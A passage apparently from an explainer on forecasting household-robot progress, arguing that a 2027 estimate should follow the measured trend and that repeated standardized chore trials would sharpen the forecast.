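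For 2027, a forecaster should give nearly all the weight to the current trend. Even one measurement shows that a robot would have to improve enormously in about a year, and the milestone estimate does not reflect this. The forecaster should use a probability close to 3% for that year, regardless of how they weight the trend for later years.

Repeating Figure's trial would improve the forecast more than finding another past milestone. If Figure or an independent tester ran 420 trials every six months, with the same chores and rules, five rounds over two years would measure a yearly doubling in the odds of success to within about 20%. The precision would be slightly lower because trials in the same home aren't independent. A forecaster could then reasonably put most of the weight on the trend for the next two or three years and use the milestones mainly for later dates.
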